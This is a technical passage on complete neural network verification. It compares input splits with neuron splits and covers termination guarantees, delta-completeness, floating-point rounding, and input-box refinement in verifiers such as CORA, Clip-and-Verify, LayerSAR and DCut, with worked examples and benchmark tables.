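So the bounds can be made arbitrarily close to the true values. Whether that is enough to finish depends on the margin between c and M, where the property is y ≤ c and M is the true maximum of y.

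If M is below c, the verifier succeeds once the error is smaller than c - M. If M is above c, inputs close to the maximum also violate the property. A small enough box near the maximum contains only such inputs, so its midpoint is a counterexample. The verifier will find it as long as it keeps returning to every open box, but a depth-first search could follow another branch forever. If M equals c, neither argument works.

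### A true property that bisection never proves

In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), and both inputs range over [-1, 1]. The maximum of y is exactly 2, which it reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = 1. The verifier must prove that y is at most 2.

However many cuts the verifier makes, one box will have (1, 1) as a corner. Let its sides be a and b, so that x1 lies in [1 - a, 1] and x2 in [1 - b, 1]. Once the box is small, z1 = x1 + x2 is positive throughout, so the first neuron is active. But z2 = x1 - x2 ranges over [-a, b], so the second neuron is unstable, and the upper edge of its triangle gives

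y ≤ x1 + x2 + b(x1 - x2 + a)/(a + b).

Both inputs have positive coefficients here, so the maximum is at (1, 1), where the bound is

2 + ab/(a + b).

This is more than 2 for all positive a and b. Halving both sides of the box halves the excess but never removes it. The second neuron's boundary, the line x1 = x2, runs through the corner, so every box at that corner contains inputs on either side of the line.

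If the verifier keeps halving both inputs, only two boxes stay open at each level, one at (1, 1) and its mirror image at (1, -1). Bisection alone can't eliminate them, so the search never finishes. ReluVal would finish in this instance because of its monotonicity check.

Neuron splits prove the property with the same three cases as before, since the bound in each is exactly 2.

If the property were that y is strictly below 2, it would be false, but bisection might still run forever. All the counterexamples lie on the edge x1 = 1, and the midpoint of a box is never on its edge. A linear program with both neurons active would return a counterexample immediately.

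### Delta-completeness

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a verifier that splits only inputs and gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for certain termination. In each box of inputs, Charon uses gradient descent to look for an input with a low value of F, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. An input with F ≤ 0 is a counterexample. If the search doesn't find one, Charon tries to prove the property using either intervals or zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that partly capture how values depend on the same inputs. If that fails, it splits the box.

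This procedure may never end, because gradient descent can miss the lowest point of F in any box, however small. Anderson and colleagues fix this by changing one test so that Charon returns an input as soon as F ≤ δ, where δ is a small positive number chosen in advance.

The proof that this version terminates makes two assumptions. Every split must shrink the diameter of the box (its longest diagonal) by at least a fixed factor λ < 1, and the diameter of the computed output region must be at most K times that of the box, for some constant K. If the original box has diameter D, then after k splits the output region has a diameter of at most K·λ^k·D, which is less than δ/2 once k is large enough. If the search then finds an input with F ≤ δ, Charon returns it and stops. Otherwise, the input it found has F > δ. Every score in the output region is within δ/2 of the corresponding score at that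 input, so the difference between two scores falls by less than δ and stays positive across the region, which proves the property for that box.

Repeated cuts along a short side can violate the first assumption because they shrink the diagonal by less and less, although Anderson and colleagues write that any cut away from the edge of the box will satisfy it. In the example, a verifier that only ever cut x2 would produce strips that get thinner and thinner but stay 2 long. Halving the longest side does satisfy the assumption, with λ equal to the square root of 1 - 3/(4d), which is 0.79 for two inputs and 0.9995 for 784.

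A delta-complete verifier's "yes" is always correct. When it answers "no", it returns an input that either violates the property or comes within δ of violating it. Because δ is measured on the outputs, there may be no true counterexample near the returned input, or anywhere else. For example, with δ = 0.01, a verifier checking whether y is at most 2 could answer "no" and return (1, 0), where y is exactly 2. It could do the same for a limit of 2.005, even though that property holds with a margin and ordinary bisection would prove it. Such false alarms can occur whenever a true property's margin is smaller than δ, though Anderson and colleagues expect them only "under certain pathological conditions". Running the network on the returned input shows whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the question is still open, and the next step is to try a smaller δ, which may need deeper splitting.

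The general branch-and-bound loop that Bunel and colleagues describe has a similar tolerance. It stops when its upper and lower bounds on the network's minimum output differ by less than a small ε, so it may not determine the sign of a minimum very close to zero.

### Why the worst case is a poor forecast

Halving each of d inputs k times gives 2^(kd) boxes, which can be compared with the 2^n cases for n unstable neurons.

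| Splits | Pieces | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, each halved 4 times | 2^20 | 1 million |
| 784 inputs, each halved once | 2^784 | 10^236 |
| 300 unstable ReLUs, all split | 2^300 | 10^90 |

The table's counts are not directly comparable. The million boxes reduce ReluVal's error bound by a factor of 16 and the 10^236 boxes only halve it, and neither is guaranteed to be enough, whereas the 10^90 neuron cases are certain to settle the question. Still, the table shows why image verifiers avoid input splits, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this "curse of dimensionality" as its reason for splitting neurons.

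These numbers are nearly useless for predicting running time, partly because a verifier stops splitting a branch as soon as its bound is good enough. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) works through an example network with four ReLUs, where splitting all four on every branch would give 16 final cases and 31 subproblems to bound. The first lower bound is -7 and the proof needs 0, but four splits are enough, giving five final cases and nine subproblems.

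Another reason is that most combinations of phases are impossible when there are few inputs. Each neuron in the first layer changes phase along a flat boundary in the input space. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer, and by a standard result in geometry, 50 flat boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. At most that many of the layer's 2^50 (about 10^15) phase combinations can therefore occur.

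The Lipschitz bound is just as pessimistic. For plain intervals in the two-neuron example, L is 4 and w is 2, so the error is at most 16/N. The formula guarantees a proof that y stays below 2.5 only when N reaches 33, which means 1,089 boxes. In fact, eight strips are enough with plain intervals, and three boxes are enough with the triangle relaxation.

Running time depends on how deep the search has to go, which can be found only by running the search. Wang and colleagues found that running time grew exponentially with both the average and the maximum depth of the search tree in 37 ACAS Xu and 60 MNIST problems that Neurify proved.

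A stronger guarantee doesn't make a verifier faster either. Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 problems from seven image classifiers and report that it solved 2.6 times more than ReluVal and 16.6 times more than Reluplex. Reluplex splits neurons and is complete, while Charon splits inputs and is only delta-complete. The result shows that a verifier guaranteed to finish can still solve few problems within a time limit. It is weak evidence about the splits themselves, because the tools differ in much else, including Charon's counterexample search and its choice of bounding method.

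### What a mixed search has to ensure

A verifier that uses both kinds of split can keep neuron splitting's guarantee of finishing, but only if it doesn't postpone neuron splits forever. A rule for choosing splits can look sensible and still postpone them forever. Suppose a verifier is trying to prove that y is at most 2. At each step, it tries every available split, computes the bound on the worse half, and chooses the split with the lowest such bound.

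It first splits x1, which leaves open the strip where x1 is in [1 - a, 1] and x2 is in [-1, 1]. For any a up to 1, it chooses as follows.

| Next split | Upper bound on the worse half | With a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| either neuron | 2 + 2a/(2 + a), no gain | 2.40 |
| x2 at 0 | 2 + a/(1 + a) | 2.33 |
| x1 at its midpoint | 2 + 2a/(4 + a) | 2.22 |

The verifier always cuts x1. Each cut settles the left part of the strip and leaves the same problem on the right, with the value of a halved. The verifier therefore keeps cutting x1 forever, although splitting one neuron and then the other would finish the proof. It never makes the first neuron split because the benefit appears only after the second.

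One way to guarantee that the search finishes is to allow at most m input splits in a row on any branch while unstable neurons remain. With n unstable neurons at the start, no branch can then be longer than n(m + 1) splits, so the search tree is finite. Switching to neuron splitting only when the number of unstable neurons falls below some limit does not guarantee this. If too many neuron boundaries meet at one point, every box around that point, however small, has too many unstable neurons to trigger the switch.

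The verifier must also pass each sign condition on to every smaller box it creates, and its final linear programs must include both these conditions and the box's bounds. Then input splits can't undo progress, since a neuron that is stable in a box is stable in every part of it. This argument covers yes-or-no questions about ReLU networks. It doesn't cover smooth activations, which have no finite set of phases to split on, or preimage computation, which needs its own stopping rule.

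### Rounding

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers mostly use floating-point numbers. Wang and colleagues give an example from ReluVal in which a neuron's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. Arithmetic precise to seven decimal places rounds this range to [0, 0]. If the next weight is 1,000, the true range becomes [0.00001, 0.00002], but the computed range is still [0, 0] and does not contain the true values.

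ReluVal and Neurify avoid this by rounding outward in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps them sound but makes them incomplete. The neuron-split proof that y is at most 2 ends with a bound of exactly 2. In a network with weights such as 0.1, which binary numbers can't represent exactly, outward rounding may push such a bound slightly above the threshold when no neurons are left to split. So in practice neuron splitting also needs a margin, though usually a tiny one. Bisection reaches a similar limit in the corner at (1, 1). After 25 halvings of each input, no 32-bit number is left between the two ends of a side, so the verifier can't cut the box again.

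Without outward rounding, even a complete algorithm can give wrong answers, as Reluplex did on two ACAS Xu networks. Errors can also come from the linear solver. Neurify uses an off-the-shelf solver, lp_solve, for its cases, and carefully rounding the formulas beforehand doesn't protect against errors inside the solver. Solving the final linear programs in exact fractions would avoid those errors, but it would be considerably slower. Even then, the proof would be about the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network does its own rounding, and for a property with no margin, that difference could change the answer.

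## How an input split settles neurons, and how a neuron split shrinks the input box

Input splits and neuron splits can each reduce the need for the other, although the counts in the previous section treat them as separate searches through boxes and phases. Cutting the input box can leave a neuron with only one possible phase, so it no longer needs a split. Fixing a neuron's phase rules out some inputs, so the verifier may be able to draw a smaller box around the rest. Two recent verifiers shrink the box this way, using the property being verified as well as neuron phases to rule out inputs.

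### How a smaller box settles neurons

Splitting one input narrows the range of every first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight on that input, and the narrower ranges carry forward to deeper layers. A neuron split directly fixes only the neuron it splits.

In the part of the two-neuron example where x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 in [-0.5, 0.5], both pre-activations, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, range over [-0.5, 1.5], so both neurons are unstable. Suppose an input split cuts x1 at 0.5. In the right half, both pre-activations lie in [0, 1.5], so both neurons are active and y = 2·x1 exactly. This also holds in any smaller box inside that half, such as x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [-0.5, 0]. In the left half, both pre-activations range over [-0.5, 1], so both neurons remain unstable. An input split can therefore settle several neurons in one half and none in the other, while a neuron split always settles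 its neuron in both branches.

If the box shrinks to a single point, every neuron is stable. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) plots the number of unstable neurons in a small example network as the input region grows from a point. The number rises in steps, and the paper notes that it rises quickly for large networks.

### How many neurons one cut settles

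This depends on the number of inputs. Roughly, if n inputs contribute equally to a first-layer neuron, halving one of them narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2n), as with ReluVal on images. Each half cuts off only one end of the range, so the neuron becomes stable there only if zero was in the part removed. If zero is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, each half settles about one in 2n of the unstable first-layer neurons.

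On this estimate, splitting one of n inputs settles one in 2n of the unstable first-layer neurons in each half. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, that is one in ten, or five neurons if all 50 in the first layer are unstable. For MNIST, which has 784 input pixels, it is one in 1,568, so a network with 250 first-layer neurons would gain at best one stable neuron in about every six halves. An input split therefore settles more first-layer neurons than a neuron split only while more than 2n of them are unstable, which means more than ten for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for MNIST. Real weights are uneven and the estimate ignores the deeper layers, so these figures are only a guide.

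Counting the neurons that each cut settles in each layer would test the estimate, but experiments in this field usually report solved problems and running times instead. The closest evidence comes from Marabou, a verifier built on the Reluplex algorithm. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of split as ways to divide a problem among eight processor cores. Marabou's solver also splits neurons within each part, so the comparison covers only how the verifier divides the problem. If a part runs out of time, Marabou divides it again. The table gives the number of problems solved with a limit of one hour per problem.

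| Test | Inputs | Problems | Undivided, one core | Divided by inputs, eight cores | Divided by neurons, eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet (runway images) | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On both image tests, dividing by inputs solved fewer problems with eight cores than the undivided solver did with one. The loss was entirely in proofs. On MNIST, proofs fell from 140 to 78, while counterexamples rose from 11 to 19. Wu and colleagues attribute this to ReLUs being hard to fix by splitting the range of a single input when the network has many inputs. They also observed that a part can take as long to solve as the whole problem, which wastes the time already spent on the whole.

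Wu and colleagues found that splitting a neuron in an early layer is more likely to tighten other bounds, because more neurons depend on it.

### From a neuron's sign to limits on the inputs

Suppose x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 in [-1, 1], and the verifier takes the case z1 ≤ 0. Since z1 = x1 + x2, x2 can be at most -x1, and so at most 0. The range of x2 therefore shrinks to [-1, 0]. This changes the range of z2 = x1 - x2 from [-1, 2] to [0, 2], so the second neuron is active without a split of its own.

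The general rule takes a linear condition a·x + c ≤ 0 and one input x_i at a time. It sets all the other inputs to the ends of their ranges that make their terms smallest, which leaves the most room for x_i. If a_i is positive, this gives

x_i ≤ -(c + the sum of the smallest values of a_j·x_j over all j ≠ i) / a_i.

If a_i is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. Updating all the limits gives the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the condition. That box may also contain inputs that violate the condition. In the example, the box still contains (1, 0), where z1 is 1.

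Let l be the smallest value of the pre-activation z over the box. In the case z ≤ 0, input x_i can move at most -l/|a_i| from the end of its range where z is smallest, so the rule helps only if the range is longer than that. With x1 in [0, 1], l is -1, so x2 can move only 1 from its lower end, which halves its range. Over the whole square, l is -2, so both inputs keep their full range and a split on z1 wouldn't shrink the box.

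The rule works best on neurons whose pre-activation range lies mostly on one side of zero. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives an example with x1 in [-1, 2] and x2 in [-2, 1]. Its two neurons have pre-activations x1 - 7·x2 + 6, which ranges over [-2, 22], and 5·x1 - x2 - 7, which ranges over [-13, 5]. The output is the first ReLU minus the second, and the property is that the output is never negative. Taking the first neuron as inactive shrinks the box to x1 in [-1, 1] and x2 in [5/7, 1], which removes 94 per cent of its area. In the remaining box, the second pre-activation is at most about -2.7, so that neuron is inactive too and the output is exactly 0. Taking the first neuron as active doesn't shrink the box, and the property fails there, since the output at (2, 1) is -1.

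Images are again the hard case. If 784 pixels contribute equally, a neuron's sign condition narrows a pixel's range only if the distance from zero to the relevant end of the neuron's range is less than 1/784 of that range's width, so the neuron must already be almost stable.

A deeper neuron's sign condition isn't linear in the inputs, so *PREMAP* (2024), a method for approximating preimages, can't add such conditions directly to its polytopes. A verifier can still use the linear functions that bound the neuron. If z ≥ 0, the upper function must be at least 0, and if z ≤ 0, the lower function must be at most 0. The second-layer neuron z3 = y - 0.5 from the previous section lies between x1 - 0.5 and x1 + 1.5. So z3 ≤ 0 implies x1 ≤ 0.5, which removes a quarter of the square, while z3 ≥ 0 implies only x1 ≥ -1.5, which removes nothing. The two resulting boxes overlap, but together they contain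 every input.

### The property as a condition on the inputs

The verifier can apply the same rule without splitting anything. Suppose the property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. Over the whole square, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the square. On the remaining strip the bound is 2.4 (see the table in the first section), which proves the property. Input splitting needed two cuts to reach the same bound.

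If the threshold is 2.1, the verifier has to repeat the step. The lower limit on x1 rises to 0.1, then 0.62, 0.87 and 0.99, after which the bound is 2.01. This takes four rounds of shrinking a single box, while halving x1 takes five cuts.

With a threshold of exactly 2, each round halves the width of the strip along x1 = 1 but never removes the strip. Like bisection, this kind of shrinking can't prove a property that holds with no margin.

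### How CORA carries the property back to the inputs

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, build this idea into the verifier CORA. It represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + G·β, where c is the centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of β, called a factor, ranges over [-1, 1]. An input box is a zonotope with one factor per input. A linear layer changes c and G but leaves the factors alone. At an unstable ReLU, CORA uses a line plus an error range, and gives the error a new factor. The output therefore depends on the same factors as the input, plus some error factors:

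y = c + G_in·β_in + G_err·β_err.

Now let the unsafe outputs be those with A·y ≤ b. The error factors are unknown, so CORA gives each the value that makes the condition easiest to satisfy. Every unsafe input must then satisfy

A·G_in·β_in ≤ b - A·c + |A·G_err|·1,

where the last term adds up the absolute values in each row. This is a linear condition on the input's own factors.

In the two-neuron example the factors of the input are x1 and x2 themselves. CORA can replace each ReLU by z/2 + 1/2 plus an error of up to 1/2 either way, which gives

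y = 1 + x1 + β3/2 + β4/2.

An output of at least 2.5 requires x1 ≥ 0.5, as before. The pre-activations are functions of the same factors, so CORA can turn the condition for a neuron split into a condition on the inputs in the same way.

Finding the exact limits of the remaining region would take two linear programs per dimension. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that attaches linear constraints to zonotopes, notes that this becomes difficult for solvers as networks grow. Koller and colleagues avoid solvers by applying the one-input-at-a-time rule above to the factors. Narrowing some factors in one pass can allow the next pass to narrow others, so CORA repeats the pass up to four times. After each split, it refines the boxes eight times, recomputing the condition each time.

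The approximation loses almost no precision. On the 45 problems of ACAS Xu property 1, replacing exact limits with the fast rule raised the average number of subproblems from 277.0 to 277.6 and cut the average time from 823 seconds to 1 second.

CORA splits both inputs and neurons, using a score to choose between them. Ladner and colleagues list it sixth in the 2026 competition, where it still combined both kinds of split with this refinement. To save memory, Koller and colleagues store only the resulting input box for each open subproblem. If nothing else records a neuron's sign condition, a neuron split that doesn't shrink the box has no lasting effect, and neuron splitting is no longer guaranteed to finish.

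### What the refinement gained

Koller and colleagues ran CORA with and without the refinement on eight tests from the 2024 competition. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without the refinement, then with it. The averages cover only problems that both versions solved.

| Test | Inputs | Average subproblems | Average time (s) | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tllverifybench | 2 | 117.6 → 110.8 | 18.7 → 36.1 | 15 → 15 | 17 → 17 |
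| linearizenn | 4 | 38.0 → 31.5 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 59 → 59 | 1 → 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 138 → 138 | 47 → 47 |
| safenlp (sentences) | 30 | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 | 298 → 311 | 575 → 652 |
| collins-rul-cnn | 400 to 800 | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 0.1 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 32 |
| dist-shift | 792 | 64.8 → 6.4 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 63 → 63 | 8 → 8 |
| cora (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 → 0.1 | 18 → 18 | 54 → 128 |
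| metaroom (images) | 5,376 | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 | 90 → 90 | 3 → 7 |

The refinement reduced the number of subproblems on every test, but the average time rose on the three with two to five inputs. Plain splitting is already quick on ACAS Xu and linearizenn, and on tllverifybench the refinement removes too few subproblems to make up for the time it takes. It did cut the time for the hardest ACAS Xu problem from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

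One neuron's sign gives little information about any one pixel, yet the savings are large on tests with hundreds of inputs. This is probably because the range left for each input depends on the gap between the condition and ruling out the whole box. For an unsafe output, the gap is the amount by which the current bound falls short of a proof. When it is small, even a single pixel's contribution can exceed it, and the box shrinks along many inputs at once.

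With the refinement, CORA found 155 more counterexamples but proved only 13 more properties, all on safenlp and none on the two image tests. The refinement discards inputs that are provably safe, so it makes sense that it helps the search for counterexamples. But these results are weak evidence that it makes image properties easier to prove. Even on safenlp, α,β-CROWN proved 421 properties in the 2024 competition, 110 more than CORA with refinement, though CORA ran on a slower machine.

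### Clip-and-Verify: clipping the box and the inner bounds

Clip-and-Verify is an addition to α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It addresses a compromise in how the verifier used split conditions. Beta-CROWN's multipliers include these conditions when bounding the output, but tightening every inner neuron's range in the same way would take too long. Existing implementations therefore compute those ranges once at the start and keep them, so a neuron that has become stable in a subproblem may still have a loose relaxation.

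Relaxed clipping needs less computation than the other method in Clip-and-Verify. It shrinks the input box with the one-input-at-a-time rule, then evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds over the smaller box. In an example from Zhou and colleagues with three inner layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all the bounds from scratch can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored ones takes 0.3 seconds.

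The other method, complete clipping, skips the box and applies the condition directly to another neuron's bound. To see the difference, take the extra first-layer neuron from the first section and write its pre-activation as z4 = x1 + x2 - 1. In the case z1 ≤ 0, relaxed clipping can't shrink the square, so z4 keeps its range of [-3, 1]. Complete clipping uses a multiplier β ≥ 0, as Beta-CROWN does for the output:

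z4 ≤ z4 - β·z1 = (1 - β)(x1 + x2) - 1.

Setting β = 1 gives z4 ≤ -1, so this neuron is inactive. One neuron split has settled two neurons without changing the box. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents a method that also uses the fact that fixing some phases can make other neurons stable.

With a single condition, the best β is either 0 or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero. Complete clipping sorts these values and finds the point where the bound stops improving, which gives the exact answer without a solver. With several conditions, it improves one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed, so the result may fall slightly short of the best bound. On a hard ACAS Xu problem, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, with an average error of 0.00085. A commercial linear-programming solver, stopped after ten steps, took 2.47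 seconds, with an average error of 0.0007.

### Results with input splits

When α,β-CROWN splits inputs, Clip-and-Verify takes its conditions from the output bounds, which the verifier would otherwise discard. Zhou and colleagues report the following totals for three tests, where complete clipping includes relaxed clipping.

| Test | Inputs | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
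| ACAS Xu | 5 | 7.2 million subproblems, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 6 | 142 million, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 1 to 308 | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on nn4sys it nearly doubled the time. Delaying clipping until after the next cut also helped, since the verifier can then clip each half of the box separately. On ACAS Xu, this delay reduced the subproblems under relaxed clipping from 3.1 million to 2.6 million.

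The ACAS Xu totals don't represent a typical problem, because a single problem accounts for 5.5 million of the 7.2 million subproblems without clipping. Complete clipping reduced that problem's count to about 112,000. On the easier problems, the average number of subproblems fell only from 12,615 to 6,350, and the time stayed at about a second. The paper's breakdown by problem implies a total of roughly 160 seconds without clipping, compared with 281 in the table, so the two figures may come from different machines. The clearest gain was on one property that α,β-CROWN couldn't prove within the time limit and complete clipping proved in 7 seconds.

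Clipping helps more on harder problems. For a six-input drone controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to prove stability in three days. It succeeded in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a version with a larger input region, only the run with complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

### Results on images

On images, α,β-CROWN splits neurons, and the conditions come from those splits. Complete clipping has an advantage over shrinking the input box here, because a neuron's sign barely restricts any single pixel but restricts a weighted sum of all the pixels, and another neuron with similar weights depends on nearly the same sum. The table compares Beta-CROWN alone with Beta-CROWN plus clipping.

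| Test | Inputs | Images verified (%) | Average subproblems | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 784 | 71.0 → 74.0 | 2,713 → 2,396 | 4.3 → 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 3,072 | 45.5 → 45.5 | 12,621 → 1,037 | 5.3 → 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 3,072 | 83.3 → 86.1 | 2,106 → 478 | 9.2 → 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 59.5 → 63.0 | 1,536 → 153 | 8.2 → 6.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 67.5 → 70.0 | 831 → 188 | 8.7 → 9.5 |

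The averages cover only verified images, so a method that also verifies harder images can look slower. The small CIFAR-10 network gives the cleanest comparison, because both versions verified the same share of images. Clipping reduced the number of subproblems there by a factor of twelve and the time by a factor of four. On the other four tests, clipping verified a modest 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points more images.

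Clipping every neuron is not always worthwhile. On another small CIFAR-10 network, clipping the 20 most promising neurons in each layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and raised the number of verified images from 84 to 86, in almost the same time. Clipping all of them reduced the average to 1,882 subproblems but doubled the time, and one image timed out. The paper's text gives a time saving of up to 19 per cent from clipping selected neurons, but its table doesn't show this. On the far smaller lsnc network, which has 275 parameters, the time fell steadily as the verifier clipped more neurons, from 13.4 seconds with none clipped to 7.7 with all clipped.

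## Cutting the input space along a neuron's boundary

CORA and Clip-and-Verify keep the input region a box and use a neuron's sign only to shrink that box. A verifier can instead cut the region exactly where the neuron changes phase. Splitting a first-layer neuron this way also splits the input, usually along a slanted boundary.

### Flat boundaries and bent ones

A first-layer pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, so the inputs where it equals zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. With two inputs this is a line. In the two-neuron example, z1 = x1 + x2 is zero along one diagonal of the square and z2 = x1 - x2 along the other. Cutting along both diagonals gives four triangles, and y is linear in each. An ordinary input split is the special case of a neuron with a single nonzero weight: a ReLU with pre-activation x1 - 0.3 changes phase exactly where an input split of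 x1 at 0.3 would cut. (Methods that compute preimages can use the same planes to divide a preimage into pieces.)

A deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron changes phase. For the second-layer neuron z3 = y - 0.5, the boundary in the right-hand triangle is the vertical line x1 = 0.25, because y equals 2·x1 there. At the two diagonals, the boundary turns and follows x1 + x2 = 0.5 to the top edge of the square and x1 - x2 = 0.5 to the bottom edge. z3 is active at (-0.5, 1) and (-0.5, -1) but not at their midpoint, so no list of linear conditions can describe its active region exactly.

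A verifier can handle this either by fixing the earlier neurons first, which leaves a straight boundary within each part, or by cutting along a linear bound on the deeper neuron, which leaves some inputs undecided.

### LayerSAR: one layer at a time

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, fix the earlier neurons first. Their verifier, LayerSAR, extends Neurify's code. It finds the first layer that still has an unstable neuron. Every ReLU before that layer has a known phase, so each pre-activation in the layer is an exact linear function of the inputs. LayerSAR picks the layer's unstable neuron with the widest range and splits it at zero. Each subproblem has at least one fewer unstable neuron, so a branch needs at most d splits if d neurons are unstable at the start. Neurify's splits on deeper neurons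 give no such limit.

For each subproblem, LayerSAR stores a list of linear conditions and a box that contains every input satisfying them. It computes bounds over the box, which is fast. It uses the conditions to check the property with a linear solver and to shrink the box. Shrinking takes two linear programs per input dimension, to find the smallest and largest values the conditions allow.

The conditions can also include the constraint that any violation of the property must satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs x and y lie in [0, 1], the neuron to split has pre-activation 3x - 2y, and a violation requires -3x + 2y - 1 > 0. The active case contradicts this, so LayerSAR discards it without computing any bounds. In the inactive case, the box shrinks to x in [0, 1/3] and y in [1/2, 1], and one more round of bounding completes the proof.

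Yin and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the design on four ACAS Xu properties across all 45 networks. The full version took 188 seconds for the 180 problems. Shrinking the range of only the first of the five inputs raised this to 436,330 seconds and increased the number of subproblems from 1.2 million to 1.5 billion. Without any shrinking, LayerSAR failed on most of the problems. A slanted cut therefore seems to help mainly because it leaves a smaller upright box. The rule for choosing a neuron within a layer mattered much less, and the slowest rule took 261 seconds.

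Choosing neurons by their gradients, regardless of layer order, performed worse, taking 7,066 seconds and leaving 21 problems undecided. The comparison disadvantages the gradient rule, because Yin and colleagues allowed it only one split per neuron, and a deeper neuron may need more.

They also compared LayerSAR with other complete verifiers on the same 180 problems, with a one-hour limit per problem. Venus and Venus2 rely on integer programming, while nnenum splits neurons and tracks sets of reachable values. Each timeout counts as an hour in the running times.

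| Verifier | Problems solved | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| LayerSAR | 180 | 188 |
| nnenum | 180 | 400 |
| Venus2 | 180 | 527 |
| Venus | 180 | 15,189 |
| Neurify | 175 | 21,443 |
| Marabou | 154 | 159,123 |

LayerSAR's 114-fold speed-up over Neurify depends heavily on five timeouts, which account for 18,000 of Neurify's 21,443 seconds. On property 1, where neither tool timed out, LayerSAR was about five times faster. Much of the gain also came from LayerSAR's search for counterexamples, which tries corners and the midpoint of each refined box. LayerSAR took 19 seconds in total on the 45 violated properties, compared with 12,540 for Neurify. These were strong results in 2022, but the ACAS Xu problems no longer separate the best verifiers.

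LayerSAR's results on MNIST were weaker. Yin and colleagues tested 25 images on three networks with a limit of ten minutes. With small changes per pixel, LayerSAR, nnenum and Venus2 all solved most problems, but at moderate changes LayerSAR's looser bounds prevented some proofs. At larger changes it did better again because it found more counterexamples. Shrinking the box also takes far more computation on MNIST, since 784 inputs need 1,568 linear programs each time.

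### DCut: cutting along a bound on a deeper neuron

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) allows a cut at any layer. Its tool, DCut, combines ReluVal's code with Neurify's relaxation, which gives each neuron a linear lower bound L and a linear upper bound U in the inputs. DCut scores the unstable neurons by their ranges and weights, working backwards from the output. It then cuts the input region along L = 0 and U = 0 for the highest-scoring neuron, which gives up to three parts, the same cases as in Neurify: L ≥ 0 (active), U ≤ 0 (inactive) and L ≤ 0 ≤ U (undecided).

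In the first layer L and U are equal, so the last part is only the boundary. For a deeper neuron it can be most of the region, as it was for z3. Only one neuron is certain to become linear after a cut, and a deeper neuron only in the outer parts. Others may become linear too. Hjort and Rezine therefore don't guarantee that DCut finishes, and they list cuts that fix several neurons at once as a desirable improvement.

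The parts are no longer boxes, but DCut's bounding method needs a box. DCut therefore chooses new axes, one of which runs in the direction of L, so that the cut becomes a limit on a single new input. A linear-programming solver finds the range of each new input under all the conditions collected so far. These programs involve only the network's inputs, however many neurons it has. The ranges form a slanted box around the region. To bound the network over this box, DCut adds a linear layer in front that converts the new inputs back to the old ones. It then repeats the bounding in the original coordinates and keeps the tightest range found so far for each neuron.

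Hjort and Rezine illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y in [0, 1] as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y - x). Repeatedly halving x doesn't prove that the output is at most 1, because the property holds with no margin. DCut cuts along y = x. In the part where y - x ≥ 0, the slanted box gives an upper bound of only 1.5. But both neurons are active there, so a second pass in the original coordinates reduces the output to exactly y, which is at most 1. The other part works the same way. The proof relies only on the neuron's known phase in each part, so an ordinary neuron split on the original box would have given the same proof.

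### The cost of regions that aren't boxes

The slanted box can still be useful, as the two-neuron example shows. When both neurons are active, y = 2·x1 on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, -1), so the true range of y is [0, 2]. The bounds that the verifier computes depend on how it represents the triangle.

| Region used for bounding | Bounds on y | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| original square, sign conditions ignored | [-2, 2] | none |
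| slanted box, z1 and z2 in [0, 2] | [0, 4] | linear programs over the inputs |
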